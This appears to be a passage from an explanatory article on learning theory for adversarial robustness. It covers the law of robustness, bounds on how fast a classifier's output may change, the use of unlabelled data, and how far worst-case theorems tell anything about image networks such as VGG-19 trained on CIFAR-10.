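A third explanation concerns smoothness. Under the "law of robustness" of Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke, fitting noisy labels with a smooth function takes many more parameters than fitting them without requiring smoothness, again on the order of mn, if the inputs are suitably spread out. Bubeck and Sellke left open how this relates to robust generalization. Work by More and colleagues connects the two through Rademacher complexity. Fitting below the noise level creates a robust generalization gap, which can only occur if the robust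 losses are complex, and a class of functions can only be that complex if it includes functions that change quickly enough. Let K be the largest change in output per unit of change in input. For arbitrary distributions, K must be at least of order m^(1/n), with or without an adversary. When only functions with a small loss are considered, the bound on K also depends on the perturbation radius.

For CIFAR-10, m^(1/n) is 1.004, so this bound is uninformative. The guaranteed gap in squared loss is also small. If labels were +1 and −1 and 1% of them were wrong at random, the noise variance would be 0.04, and the guaranteed gap could not exceed that. By comparison, each misclassified image adds at least 1 to the squared loss before averaging.

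### What the theory predicted

The theory's clearest practical success is its prediction that unlabelled data can improve robustness. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust learning can need many more examples than standard learning, and the theory of self-training then predicted that unlabelled inputs could supply them. Experiments on real photographs confirmed this in 2019. However, the Gaussian model cannot be used to predict how much accuracy half a million images will add.

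In most of the other cases where theory matches practice, the theory came after the observation. Researchers had already seen large robust gaps when Montasser and colleagues proved that RERM can fail, and *Strength in Numbers* reported gains from ensembles a few months before that theorem. The stability and curvature explanations of robust overfitting also followed its discovery. The scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues, however, predicted the results of training on datasets that they had not used to fit it, and no PAC bound has done that for image networks.

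There are good reasons to think the worst-case results are uninformative about images. They allow any distribution and any perturbation map, and the proof that proper learners fail depends on contrived classifiers. Image classifiers are used on one kind of data, and benchmarks perturb it within simple norm balls. An engineer also cannot use an error bound many times larger than 100% to choose which network to train.

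The theorems are more useful for judging what a measurement can establish. The VGG-19's low robust training error would be strong evidence of robustness if uniform convergence held and there were enough data. For some hypothesis classes, no amount of data makes robust training error strong evidence. The network's test error shows that inferring robustness from training error can fail in practice too, although the reason could simply be that 50,000 images are too few.
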